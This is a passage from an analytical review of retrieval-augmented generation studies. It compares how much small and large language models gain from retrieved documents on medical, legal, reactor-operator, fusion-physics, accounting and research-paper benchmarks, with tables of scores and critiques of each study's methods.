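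The prompt may have caused the bias. The closed-book prompt asked for the letter first and the explanation afterwards, so most models chose an answer before writing out any reasoning. The runs with documents used a different template, and the new wording might have removed the bias even without any passages. Running Llama 3.1 8B with the retrieval template and no documents would test this.

Claims (b) and (c) fail whatever the cause. With documents, the 8B model scored 29 points below DeepSeek R1 closed-book, 31 points below DeepSeek R1 with the same documents, and about 20 points below the average human user.

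Tarabanis and colleagues conclude that retrieval can help smaller open-weight models close the gap, and their abstract describes Mistral Large 2 with retrieval as comparable to GPT-4o. Mistral Large 2 has 123B parameters, so it is small only compared with DeepSeek R1. Its score of 78.0% is three points below GPT-4o's closed-book score and seven points below GPT-4o's score with the documents.

### Ten biomedical datasets, 7B to 72B

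*When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, by Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, is the broadest of the medical studies. It tests five models from 2024: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each model answered questions from ten datasets. Seven require written answers, and the other three are multiple-choice exams: MedQA, MedMCQA (from Indian medical entrance exams) and six medical subjects from MMLU, a general knowledge test.

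The researchers paired four search methods with four corpora. Two methods match words (BM25 and the older, related TF-IDF), one uses the medical model MedCPT to match meaning, and one combines the BM25 and MedCPT rankings. The corpora were 16.2 million PubMed abstracts, 125,847 textbook passages, 1.2 million posts from the question site Yahoo Answers, and 112,165 patient questions with doctors' replies from HealthCareMagic. Each language model received the top five passages.

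The table gives the average accuracy on the three exam sets. The range in the last column runs from the worst corpus to the best.

| Model (all 2024) | Closed-book | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 75.7% | 68.6% to 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.3% | 79.7% to 81.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 77.3% to 80.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86.4% | 82.3% to 86.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 85.6% | 84.0% to 84.9% |

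Claim (a) fails for all three small models with every corpus, and claims (b) and (c) also fail. Giving the small and large versions of a model the same documents widened the gap between them in seven of eight comparisons. With PubMed abstracts, for example, Llama 3.1 8B went from 3.6 to 6.0 points behind the 70B version.

Scores changed little with the search method or with the choice between expert and lay sources. Nourbakhsh and colleagues take this as a sign that the models make poor use of evidence. The similar scores fit equally well with another explanation, that the search seldom found the deciding fact in either the textbooks or the Yahoo Answers posts. The paper does not report a hit rate for the exam questions, so its results cannot separate the two explanations.

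### Closed-book scores that look too high

Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.8% closed-book on MedQA in this study, far above any other measurement of the model. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) tested 56 models on MedQA in several languages, and in one run Llama 3.1 8B's best score in any language was 66.3%. *Med-R³* (2025) reports 31.2% for the same model, and even after training on medical questions and with a search tool, it reached 75.9%. Two models with extra medical training also scored lower, Meditron3 8B at 62.7% in *MedPsy* (Vitabile, Buffa and colleagues, 2026) and Med42 8B at 55.5% in Sultana and colleagues' test.

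Those other scores range from 31% to 76%, so prompts and scoring rules clearly change MedQA results by tens of points. The other two small models also scored much higher in Nourbakhsh and colleagues' test than in the multilingual run. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 83.7%, compared with a best of 62.1% in the multilingual run, and Mistral 7B scored 77.9%, compared with a best of 29.1%.

Scoring is a more likely explanation than contamination, which would also have affected the other tests of the same models on the same questions. The prompts printed in the paper ask for an answer without telling the model to name a letter, so the researchers had to work out its choice from free text of up to 300 tokens. A lenient method would raise every score.

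An experiment with worked examples also suggests that the scoring method affects the results. Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.9% on the exam questions with one example in the prompt, but 10.1% with ten. Guessing on four-option questions would give about 25%, so the lower score suggests that many replies were marked wrong because of their form. The researchers say that the long prompt overwhelmed the model. That may be right, but the accuracy figures would then partly measure whether a reply has the expected form.

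The 83.8% is therefore not evidence that a closed-book 8B model is nearly as good as a large one. The test also separates model sizes poorly, which weakens it as evidence on claims (b) and (c). Qwen 2.5 7B beat the 72B version on MedQA by 1.8 points, but in the multilingual run the 72B version's best score was 17 points higher than the 7B version's. Some MedQA scores with retrieval also look odd. Llama 3.1 70B scored 91.7% when it searched Yahoo Answers and 81.1% when it searched medical textbooks.

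The losses with retrieval are more believable than the scores without it, because the same scoring method applied to both. Kim and colleagues also saw Llama 3.1 8B lose accuracy on exam-style questions, and in the MedRAG test Mixtral 8×7B (2023) lost four points on MedQA. But retrieved passages can change the form of a model's reply as well as its content, so the size of the losses is uncertain.

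### PubMedQA with relevant and unrelated passages

To test the models separately from the search, Nourbakhsh and colleagues used PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed abstracts. They kept 100 questions for which a language model judged that all four search methods had retrieved enough information to answer. In a second run, they mixed 20 unrelated documents with the retrieved ones. The table gives the results with BM25.

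| Model (all 2024) | Closed-book | Relevant passages | Relevant passages and 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 38% | 35% | 25% |

When given relevant passages, Llama 3.1 8B gained 17 points and passed the 70B version's closed-book score, so claims (a) and (b) hold. Claim (c) fails because the 70B version gained 25 points with the passages. The two Qwen models gained nothing. Each score is based on only 100 questions and has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a three-point difference could easily be due to chance.

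On PubMedQA, a relevant passage can still lead to the wrong answer, because the reference answer is the conclusion of one particular paper and another abstract on the same topic may report a different result. A model that follows the other abstract is marked wrong even if it read that abstract correctly. This may partly explain why the gains were smaller than in the MedRAG test, where GPT-3.5 rose from 36.0% to 67.4%.

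The unrelated documents lowered every model's accuracy to between 23% and 35%, whichever search method supplied the relevant ones. Guessing at random among yes, no and maybe would give 33%. Model size did not prevent the drop. Llama 3.1 70B lost 40 points and finished four points behind the 8B version, which meets the definition of claim (c) only because both models were doing no better than guessing. Twenty unrelated documents are a severe test, but Kim and colleagues found that ordinary medical searches also return mostly irrelevant text.

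### Ten rheumatology cases

Felde, Buchkremer and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim for small models in *Low-energy small language models with retrieval-augmented generation can surpass large-model performance*. They gave five models ten anonymized cases from a German rheumatology center and asked for a diagnosis and a treatment. Each model worked with and without retrieval, and with and without being told the diagnosis. Retrieval returned three passages from European, American and Scottish guidelines. Two senior rheumatologists rated the answers.

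The score was F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's diagnoses that are right) with recall (the share of the right diagnoses that it names):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

With a precision of 80% and a recall of 65%, F1 is 72%.

Mixtral 8×7B with retrieval had the best scores, 72% for diagnosis and 73% for treatment. The next best were two models without retrieval, Nvidia's Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B (2024) with 71% for diagnosis and Alibaba's Qwen-Turbo 2.5 (2024) with 72% for treatment.

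These figures do not support the title. Felde and colleagues call any model with fewer than 100B parameters small. That includes Nemotron 70B, though they advise interpreting it separately. They also list Qwen-Turbo as small, although Alibaba has not published its size. The one-point leads are therefore over other models in the "small" group. The paper's summary of top scores includes the two models they class as large, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only for a different measure, which rates how well an answer keeps to the facts. On that measure, Mixtral with retrieval scored 81% and Claude without it scored 80%. Mixtral has about 47B parameters and uses about 13B for each token, and no model in the test is known to have 10B or fewer.

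A one-point difference over ten cases is also far too small to rank models, especially since each top score is the best of several conditions. The two rheumatologists agreed on 73% of their ratings, so a different pair of raters could easily have reversed the order. The researchers acknowledge that ten cases are too few for significance tests. They report that 9% of all answers were unsuitable for clinical use, for example because a model based its recommendation on earlier treatments the patient had never received.

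### Questions written from two stroke guidelines

Vach, Gliem and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval Augmented Generation-enhanced Large Language Models for Question Answering*, found a much larger gain from retrieval than most exam studies have. An experienced neuroradiologist and a radiologist wrote 85 questions about two German guidelines, one on narrowing of the carotid artery and one on acute stroke. The search covered the same guidelines, split into 770 passages, and returned five passages per question. Two specialists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which model had written it.

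GPT-4o-mini (2024) answered 20.0% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 57.6% with it. OpenAI has not published the model's size, so it is only a rough proxy for a small model. Given the same retrieved passages, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) scored 64.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scored 70.6%.

Claim (a) clearly holds. Vach and colleagues did not run the larger models closed-book, so claim (b) remains untested. On claim (c), GPT-4o-mini scored 13 points lower than Claude, but the difference was not statistically significant with 85 questions. The researchers traced 80% of the wrong answers to the search and 16% to reasoning. Claude made no reasoning errors, so better search would probably have helped it too.

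### The three claims, study by study

The table gives the four scores, in percent, for one small and one large model in each test. DeepSeek R1 dates from 2025 and the other models from 2024.

| Test and models | S0 | SR | L0 | LR | (a) Improves | (b) Reaches large closed-book | (c) Reaches large with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiology: Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek R1 | 24.9 | 57.5 | 86.9 | 88.1 | Yes, but inflated | No | No |
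| Three exam sets, PubMed search: Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 82.8 | 80.9 | 86.4 | 86.9 | No | No | No |
| Three exam sets, PubMed search: Qwen 2.5 7B, 72B | 83.3 | 79.7 | 85.6 | 84.3 | No | No | No |
| PubMedQA, relevant passages: Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 41 | 58 | 41 | 66 | Yes | Yes | No |
| PubMedQA, unrelated documents added: Llama 3.1 8B, 70B | 41 | 30 | 41 | 26 | No | No | Only because both fail |
| Stroke guidelines: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.0 | 57.6 | – | 70.6 | Yes | Not tested | No, but not significant |
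| Rheumatology: no model known to have 10B or less | – | – | – | – | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

### Why the results differ

Differences in closed-book scores explain a good part of the disagreement. The break-even formula implies that a model with a higher closed-book score gains less from the same search and needs a higher hit rate to gain at all.

The cardiology results show the same tendency, but starting scores do not fully explain the gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet started at 76.6% and still gained the equivalent of 40% of the questions it had missed, almost as much as the two weakest models in the table. Mistral Large 2 started three points lower and gained 16% on the same measure. The models wrote their own search queries, so Claude may have searched better.

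How well the corpus matches the questions matters at least as much. The stroke questions came directly from the guidelines that the system searched. In cardiology the match was nearly as close, because the American College of Cardiology produces both the question bank and many of the guidelines. Among their seven written-answer sets, Nourbakhsh and colleagues found a clear gain only on BioASQ, whose questions experts write from PubMed literature. With PubMed abstracts in the prompt, the overlap between Llama 3.1 8B's answers and the reference answers rose from 21.7 to 27.4 on a scale of 100. On the other six sets, which are mostly health questions from the public, the score usually changed by less than one point.

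The source of the questions also determines what a model has to do with a passage. A PubMedQA question asks about one finding, which a single abstract can settle. A licensing question, like the one about the woman with colitis, often requires a diagnosis first. In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested both kinds with the same search. For Qwen 2.5 72B, retrieval added 38 points on PubMedQA and one point on MedQA.

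Li and Zhu also tested Qwen 2.5 at six sizes from 0.5B to 72B and found that the gain from retrieval grew slightly with size, the opposite of the pattern in cardiology. Their scores need some caution, because most of those for two older models, Meditron 70B and PMC-LLaMA 13B, are within about 0.1 points of the 2024 MedRAG figures even though the search set-up was different. The scores for those two models may not be independent measurements.

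Differences in search methods also add to the spread in results. Nourbakhsh and colleagues supplied five passages, while the cardiology test used up to 15, and they did not try rewriting, reranking or filtering. In Kim and colleagues' study, rewriting and filtering roughly tripled the gain of Llama 3.1 8B.

The large gains therefore seem limited to favorable conditions: a low starting score, a corpus from the same source as the questions, and questions that one passage can answer. Licensing exams usually meet none of these conditions. Gains on specialist board exams fall between these large gains and those on licensing exams. With a textbook as the corpus, Llama 3 8B gained at most 6 points in anesthesiology, and Qwen 2.5 7B gained 16 points in radiology with a multi-step search.

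### General models against clinical tools

Doctors already use commercial products that combine a language model with medical documents. A study in *Nature Medicine* (2026) compared two of them, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general models. TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments* names these as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. In his Jerusalem Post column *A surprise in the AI world*, the oncologist Ido Wolf writes that the test had three parts: 500 questions in the style of the US licensing exam, 500 tasks that measured agreement with physicians' judgment, and 100 questions that clinicians had asked during their work.

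The general models scored higher than the medical tools in all three parts. On the licensing questions, Gemini scored 97.4% and GPT 94.2%. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. The gap was much larger in the second part, on open-ended medical conversations, where GPT scored 88.0%, Gemini 79.3% and Claude 77.0%, compared with 62.6% for OpenEvidence and 61.3% for UpToDate.

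UpToDate disputed the findings, objecting that the sample was limited and impossible to reproduce and that the study lacked a rigorous clinical reference standard (Spichak, 2026, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*). The researchers had published their scoring rubric and some sample questions from clinicians, but not the full set. The objection applies mainly to the third part, because the licensing questions have fixed answers. However, the licensing questions are also where contamination could most easily favor the general models.

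Some coverage presents the result as a defeat for small models. The headline of an article on the German technology site heise (Dennstädt, in *Medicine*) calls the clinical tools "specialized small language models". The sizes of the models inside OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI appear to be undisclosed, as are those of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The study therefore compares products and cannot test any of the three claims about size. Outside testers also cannot switch off the document search in a commercial tool, so there is no closed-book score to show whether the documents helped or hurt.

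The result counts against the idea that access to medical literature alone puts a system ahead of the strongest general models. In the cardiology study, OpenEvidence had scored 81.3%, level with closed-book GPT-4o and below DeepSeek R1. Wolf reports that when his oncology group restricted models to selected literature and guidelines, the answers did not necessarily improve and sometimes got worse. That is one clinician's experience, but GPT-5.4 also lost accuracy when Kim and colleagues gave it retrieved passages.

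In *A corpus-specific clinical RAG system matches or outperforms newer frontier LLMs*, Reddy, Mandke and colleagues (2026) tested VITA, a clinical retrieval system, on 4,023 health questions from HealthBench. VITA searches guidelines, data on antibiotic resistance in India, national drug lists and treatment protocols for hospitals with few resources. HealthBench uses a judging model to score answers against rubrics written by physicians. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, VITA earned 51.9% of the possible points, compared with 46.1% for GPT-5.4 and 42.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

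Reddy and colleagues then repeated the test on 500 questions with newer models and with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a judge from a different developer. This time, VITA and GPT-5.5 (2026) did not differ significantly in average score per question. VITA kept its advantage in accuracy and completeness but scored lower on communication. Weaker communication may also explain part of the clinical tools' deficit in the *Nature Medicine* conversations. VITA's architecture is proprietary, so its result does not show how large a model must be to reach this level with a well-chosen corpus.

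## Results in law, reactor operation and research science

The web holds a lot of medical text, so even a small model learns a fair amount of medicine in training. Hwang and colleagues argue that reactor operation is different because most of its documentation consists of regulatory filings, vendor manuals and plant procedures that are confidential or hard to find online. On a subject like this, a model should know less without retrieved documents and gain more from having them. The law of a single country may be an intermediate case, since models have probably seen less of it than of medicine.

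### Fusion physics and reactor fundamentals

Specialists at Los Alamos National Laboratory wrote the 250 questions in *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications*. The questions concern a form of fusion in which a laser or another driver compresses a fuel capsule until it ignites. Nearly all require an explanation, a derivation, an equation or a calculated number. Each model answered every question three times, and three language models graded the answers from 0 to 100. In the retrieval test, two systems that search the scientific literature, URSA and Open Deep Research, supplied evidence to the models.

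| Model (both 2026) | Closed-book | With URSA | With Open Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 34.7 | 48.5 | 49.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.2 | 63.9 | 64.5 |

Gemma 4 started 28.5 points behind GPT-5.4. URSA closed 48% of that gap, and Open Deep Research closed 52%. With the same kind of evidence, GPT-5.4 gained at most 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error, and still led Gemma 4 by about 15 points.

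Gemma improved because it made fewer critical physics errors, such as wrong units, inconsistent dimensions or an incorrect equation. GPT-5.4 showed no comparable improvement. The scoring rule probably magnifies Gemma's gain, because an answer with a critical error can score at most 40. A model that finds the right equation in a paper may therefore gain up to 60 points on one question. Search may help less with arithmetic. Numerical questions were the hardest for every model closed-book, and graders found critical errors in 58% to 71% of numerical answers, depending on the model.

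The two search systems performed about equally well. Open Deep Research was twice as fast but used about 3.4 times as many tokens. The researchers also trained a 49B model on about 1.3 million scientific documents and then on a million question-and-answer pairs, which raised its score by 10.7 points. Gemma gained more from search with no additional training, but the two models differ too much for a strict comparison.

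The reactor study has a clearer pass mark. Until 2021, candidates for a US reactor operator's license took the Generic Fundamentals Examination, which covered reactor theory, thermodynamics and plant components. Hwang and colleagues tested Gemma 4 31B on fourteen past exams, seven for each of the two US reactor types, and scored each exam separately, as the regulator did. Candidates needed at least 80% without rounding up, or 40 correct answers on a 50-question exam.

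The corpus was seven volumes of Department of Energy handbooks that the regulator recommends for preparation. The researchers also fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on 3,577 questions from the regulator's public question banks, with step-by-step explanations by Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The table gives the accuracy over all 697 questions and, in brackets, the number of papers passed.

| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Closed-book | Retrieval, fixed-length passages | Retrieval, passages that follow the handbooks' sections |
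|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 51.9% (0) | 62.3% (0) | 64.6% (0) |
| Fine-tuned model | 75.6% (4) | 79.8% (8) | 77.6% (5) |

With fixed-length passages, retrieval alone added 10.3 points and fine-tuning alone added 23.7. Together they added 27.8 points, less than the 34.0-point sum of the separate gains. Retrieval added only 4.2 points to the fine-tuned model, which had already learned some of the handbooks' content from training questions that cover much of the same material.

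The best type of passage also changed with fine-tuning. Hwang and colleagues suggest that the original model needed a complete explanation from one section, while the fine-tuned model needed only the deciding fact. Overlapping fixed-length passages make each fact easier to find by repeating it.

The best set-up scored slightly higher on questions for pressurized water reactors (80.2%) than on those for boiling water reactors (79.3%), but it passed fewer of the pressurized-water exam papers, three of seven compared with five of seven. The lower boiling-water average is due to a score of 68% on the March 2015 paper. The original model had scored close to its usual level on that paper, so the researchers suspect that the training set included too few questions on some of its topics. Scores on a single paper also have a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so the model is near the pass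 mark but does not reliably clear it.

Retrieved fixed-length passages raised the original model's accuracy on text-only questions from 47.2% to 62.2%, but lowered it on questions with a diagram or graph from 71.3% to 62.5%. The passages contained only text and may have distracted the model.

The study does not test claims (b) and (c) because it includes no larger model. The fine-tuned scores may be slightly too high. The regulator took 40 of the 50 questions on each paper directly from its public banks and wrote five more by modifying bank questions. The researchers removed exact matches from the training set, but reworded versions could remain.

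### Polish procurement law and the cost of intermediate steps

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for membership take a test of 50 questions, most with three options, and then write a judgment on a case. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) tested Bielik, GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, all from 2025, on this exam. Bielik is an 11B open-weight model trained mainly on Polish text, and is just above the limit for a small model. The developers of GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet have not published the sizes of these two models.

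The basic retrieval system found ten provisions in the relevant statutes and regulations and added them to the prompt. The advanced system also searched judgments, official summaries and a commentary on the procurement law, matching both words and meaning. The model under test first rewrote the exam question as a research question for this search, then had to process the results over many separate calls.

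| Model | Past papers: closed-book | Basic | Advanced | 2025 exam: closed-book | Basic | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 77.9% | 80.7% | 88.4% | 72% | 78% | 74% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.5% | 68.7% | 85.1% | 64% | 62% | 40% |
| Bielik 11B | 65.9% | 68.3% | 77.4% | 64% | 72% | 70% |

On the 249 questions from past papers, the advanced system raised Bielik by 11.5 points, to within half a point of GPT-4.1's closed-book score. This closed 96% of the gap, so claim (b) very nearly holds. But GPT-4.1 gained 10.5 points from the same system, so its lead fell only from 12.0 points to 11.0 when both models used documents.

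Bielik carried out every intermediate step of the advanced system itself, and Karp and colleagues attribute its weaker final result to its limitations at those steps. If it rewrites a question badly, the system retrieves the wrong provisions, and later steps can't recover the missing ones. In a hypothetical case where an answer depends on four steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete all four 81% of the time, while a model that gets each right 85% of the time would do so only 52% of the time.

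But the scores don't isolate this effect. Moving from basic to advanced retrieval raised Bielik's score by 9.1 points and GPT-4.1's by 7.7, so Bielik's handling of the extra steps did not widen the gap. A direct test would have Bielik answer from the passages GPT-4.1 found and compare its score with the 77.4% it reached using passages it found itself.

The many calls also take time. In the live 2025 exam, Claude hit its provider's request limits and answered only 30 of the 50 questions within the hour. It got 20 right, which is the 40% in the table. A local model has no such limit, but its calls must share one machine. In experiments for the written part, Bielik made so many formatting errors that the researchers dropped the required format and had GPT-4o restructure its output. An institution that chose a local model for confidentiality could not use that fix. None of the models passed the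 written part.

The advanced search system was best for all three models on past papers, but on the live 2025 exam basic retrieval did better for GPT-4.1 and Bielik. The exam had only 50 questions, so these differences amount to one or two answers. Adding the answer options to the basic search query raised Bielik to 78%, above GPT-4.1's closed-book 72%, but the questions lawyers face in practice don't come with answer options. Bielik was also allowed up to 1,000 tokens of output, while the commercial models were limited to ten, so only Bielik could write out its reasoning.

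Retrieval adds little when a model already knows the law. In *Annotated Surrogate Retrieval for Polish Statutory Law* (2026), a model correctly answered 92.7% of 300 three-option questions closed-book, 96.3% with retrieval and 94.3% with the correct article in the prompt. None of the differences is statistically significant. The paper suggests its model had seen Polish legal material in training and could often eliminate the wrong options without a source.

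### Bar and state exams in Japan and Germany

*XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) tested models on the multiple-choice section of the Japanese bar exam, which has 77 questions worth 175 points. The corpus held the current text of 8,141 laws and about 31,000 summaries of court decisions. The search matched text by both words and meaning, then reranked the results. It looked up each lettered statement in a question separately, because the statements often concern different articles.

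| Model (all 2026) | 2024 exam (pass mark 93) | 2026 exam (pass mark 99) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, closed-book | 69 | 76 |
| Gemma 4 12B with retrieval | 90 | 101 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B, closed-book | 79 | 88 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B with retrieval (mean of four runs) | 111.8 | 108.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 173 | 171 |

Retrieval raised the 12B model's score from well below the pass mark to just above it on the 2026 paper and just below it on the 2024 paper. Repeated runs of one system on one paper differed by 10 to 16 points, so whether a single run this close to the pass mark passes is partly luck. Claude scored at least 70 points higher on both papers. Shin's tables don't show whether Claude had the documents, but claim (c) fails either way.

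Shin's finished system, which adds fine-tuning and voting over several answers to the 27B model, earned 87% of the civil-law points in the 2024 and 2026 papers combined but only 49% of the constitutional-law points. The corpus helps explain the gap, because it consists mostly of statutes and is least useful for constitutional questions, which depend on case-law reasoning about rights. On the patent attorney exam, the system answered 12 of 40 patent questions correctly, where guessing would give 8. Shin suspects that the search often found the right statute but the wrong provision.

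German exam essays are a harder test. In *GPBam*, Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) used 81 practice cases in public law from a course that prepares students for the state examination. The model receives the facts of a case, about 900 words on average, and must write a complete legal opinion. The reference solutions average about 7,000 words and cite 52 different provisions, of which the case facts mention only a few. Three language models graded the essays against these solutions, with no human grades as a check.

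Without retrieval, 32 models scored between 4.8 and 76.4 out of 100. The three models with fewer than 10B parameters came last, scoring 4.8 to 7.5. Zubaer and colleagues then tested seven open-weight models, the smallest with 24B parameters, with eight retrieval set-ups. They also gave the models the text of the provisions cited in the solution, covering 91% of the citations. The table shows three of the models.

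| Model | Closed-book | Best search set-up | Cited provisions supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, 284B (2026) | 43.8 | 47.9 | 47.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | 32.9 | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B (2025) | 22.0 | 22.9 | 25.2 |

With the provisions in the prompt, Mistral Small closed only 15% of the gap to DeepSeek's closed-book score. DeepSeek gained slightly more from the same text, so its lead grew from 21.8 to 22.7 points when both models had the provisions. Every model cited fewer than half of the provisions it received. The exam requires candidates to recognize the legal issues in a set of facts, test each requirement and argue to a conclusion, and the wording of a statute gives little help with these tasks.

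Models that recited statutes more accurately from memory also wrote better essays, with a rank correlation of 0.92, even though supplying the statutes helped only a little. The most likely explanation is that models learn statutory wording from court decisions and commentaries that also show how lawyers apply it. Accurate recitation would then be a sign of broader legal knowledge that the statute text alone does not contain.

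The search performed poorly because cases and statutes use different language. The facts of a case call for legal doctrines that statutes rarely name. Zubaer and colleagues found the doctrinal terms they checked in 38.5% of court decisions but only 0.39% of statute passages. Their basic combination of word and embedding search returned 3.5% of the cited provisions in its ten passages. When a language model named the provisions it expected to apply and software looked them up, the share rose to 9.0%. Like query rewriting, this method depends on what the model already remembers.

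### Accounting and finance exams

Accounting provides one favorable result. *AI-Enabled Question-Answering for Chartered Accountancy* (2026) tested a retrieval system called CA-ThinkFlow on fourteen papers of the Indian chartered accountancy exam. The system averaged 52.9%, while the natural baseline, a closed-book 14B version of DeepSeek R1 (2025), scored 37.5%. Llama 3.1 405B scored 48.0% and GPT-4o 54.4% (both 2024). Retrieval would therefore have closed about 91% of the gap between the baseline and GPT-4o, and claim (b) holds against the 405B model. The results include no retrieval scores for the larger models, so claim (c) remains open.

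Much of CA-ThinkFlow's advantage comes from the entry-level papers. It scored 77.8% on the first one, while GPT-4o scored 50.0%. On the twelve more advanced papers it averaged 48.3%, six points behind GPT-4o. Many of these papers seem to have only about fifteen questions, so a single answer can change a score by almost seven points.

Large models show the reverse pattern on Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reports that retrieval brought gains of up to 8.64% at the higher levels, which use long cases, and minimal gains on foundational questions. Both results make sense if the models in the CFA study already knew the basics and the 14B model did not.

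A corpus can also lack the information required to answer the questions. For *FinExam-10K*, Lin, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 10,198 questions modeled on the CFA exams and a similar qualification in risk management. Their corpus consisted of financial functions, short programs that implement formulas. With these functions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1 corrected 505 wrong answers but got 538 previously right ones wrong, so its accuracy fell from 79.8% to 79.4%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 1.3 points. A language model that screened the functions for GPT-4o found nothing relevant for 69% of the questions. Many of the questions test judgment or professional standards, where formulas don't help.

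Small models had far more room to improve on this exam. In closed-book testing, three finance-specialized models of 7B and 8B parameters scored between 52% and 68%, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) scored 85.3%. Lin and colleagues didn't test the small models with retrieval, which would have been the most useful comparison for a finance department.

### Questions about research papers

Kelber and colleagues built a search system for scientists that first classifies each request. For general questions, it searches for passages in 165,000 open-access papers. For summaries, it retrieves the full text of one paper, and for questions about authors or citation counts, it queries a structured database. They tested Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B (both 2024) on 108 questions whose answers combine several papers. Language models rated the answers for organization, coverage and relevance on a scale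 of 1 to 5.

| Model | Quality, closed-book | Quality with retrieval | Citation accuracy with retrieval (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.19 | 3.72 | 17.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.32 | 4.04 | 24.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuned for the task | – | 4.00 | 20.4% |

Before fine-tuning, retrieval lowered both models' quality ratings. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long prompts with several passages make writing harder for small models. But without retrieval, neither model produced any verifiable citations, and a scientist can hardly use an answer that gives no sources. With fine-tuning, the 3B model came within 0.04 points of the 8B model on quality, but its citations were still less accurate.

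The choice of corpus mattered more on PubMedQA's medical research questions. The corpus consists mainly of computer science and physics papers, and searching it lowered the 3B model's score from 64.4% closed-book to 49.1% and the 8B model's from 64.8% to 45.9%. With the correct medical abstract in the prompt, the 8B model gained 10.8 points over its closed-book score, while the 3B model lost 2.0, although the two had scored about the same closed-book.

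*Can Retrieved Knowledge Replace Model Size?* argues from these results that retrieval and scale are complementary. Retrieval supplies current facts and citations that extra parameters cannot, while extra parameters improve how the model reads and organizes the evidence. The paper's largest model has only 8B parameters, so the tests don't show how close either model would come to a much larger one.

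### What the model lacks and what the corpus holds

A closed-book score shows how much room a model has to improve, but it doesn't show whether documents can fill that room. For that, two quantities matter:

largest possible gain ≈ k × c

Here k is the share of questions that the model misses because it lacks a fact, and c is the share of those missing facts that the corpus contains. If a model misses 40% of the questions for lack of a fact, and the corpus contains three-quarters of those facts, retrieval can add at most about 30 percentage points. Imperfect search, poor use of evidence and distraction all reduce the gain further.

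On the Polish test where the model scored 92.7% closed-book, k could not exceed 7.3%. When Kelber and colleagues searched physics papers for medical facts, c was close to zero. In the reactor study, fine-tuning lowered k, and the gain from retrieval shrank too. The German essays lost most of their points on applying the law, so k was much smaller than their low scores suggest.

Shin estimated this ceiling directly by giving the 27B model the correct articles for 511 true-or-false statements on the Japanese Civil Code and 140 four-option questions on specialized statutes.

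| Qwen 3.8 27B (2026) | Closed-book | With retrieval | With the correct articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Code | 64.8% | 79.5% | 80.6% |
| Specialized statutes | 58.0% | 77.0% | 93.6% |

On the Civil Code, search provided nearly all of the possible gain from retrieval, and the model still misjudged about one statement in five when given the right article. More parameters or better training would therefore help more than better search. On the specialized statutes, supplying the correct articles added 35.6 points and search added 19.0, so better search could add up to another 16.6.

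Retrieval narrows the gap between a small model and a large one only if the corpus contains facts that the large model has learned and the small one has not.

| Test | Small model's gap closure | Large model's lead, closed-book | Large model's lead, both with documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fusion: Gemma 4, GPT-5.4 (Open Deep Research) | 52% | 28.5 points | 15.1 points |
| Polish past papers: Bielik 11B, GPT-4.1 (advanced retrieval) | 96% | 12.0 points | 11.0 points |
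| German essays: Mistral Small 3.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash (cited provisions) | 15% | 21.8 points | 22.7 points |

The fusion literature apparently added little to what GPT-5.4 had learned in training, so only Gemma gained and GPT-5.4's lead shrank by almost half. In Polish procurement law, both models lacked much of the case law and commentary, and they gained about equally. Documents therefore help every model more where specialist text is scarce, but they don't necessarily help the small model most. On the general medical exams, by contrast, strong models often gained nothing.

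These exams cover only material that a model could have seen in training. The reactor exams leave out site-specific regulations, technical specifications and emergency operating procedures, which candidates are tested on in a separate exam for their own plant. On that exam, a large model's stored facts would count for less, and its lead would depend more on how well it searches, reads and reasons.

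## Training and multi-step search as ways to raise the gain

A system can search and read better without more parameters or documents. It can search several times, aiming each search at one part of the question. Further training can teach a small model to write better queries and make better use of what it finds. Both approaches raise small models' scores, but most systems that use them also depend on a larger model at some stage, so the gain does not come from the documents alone.

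### RaR: a search for each answer option

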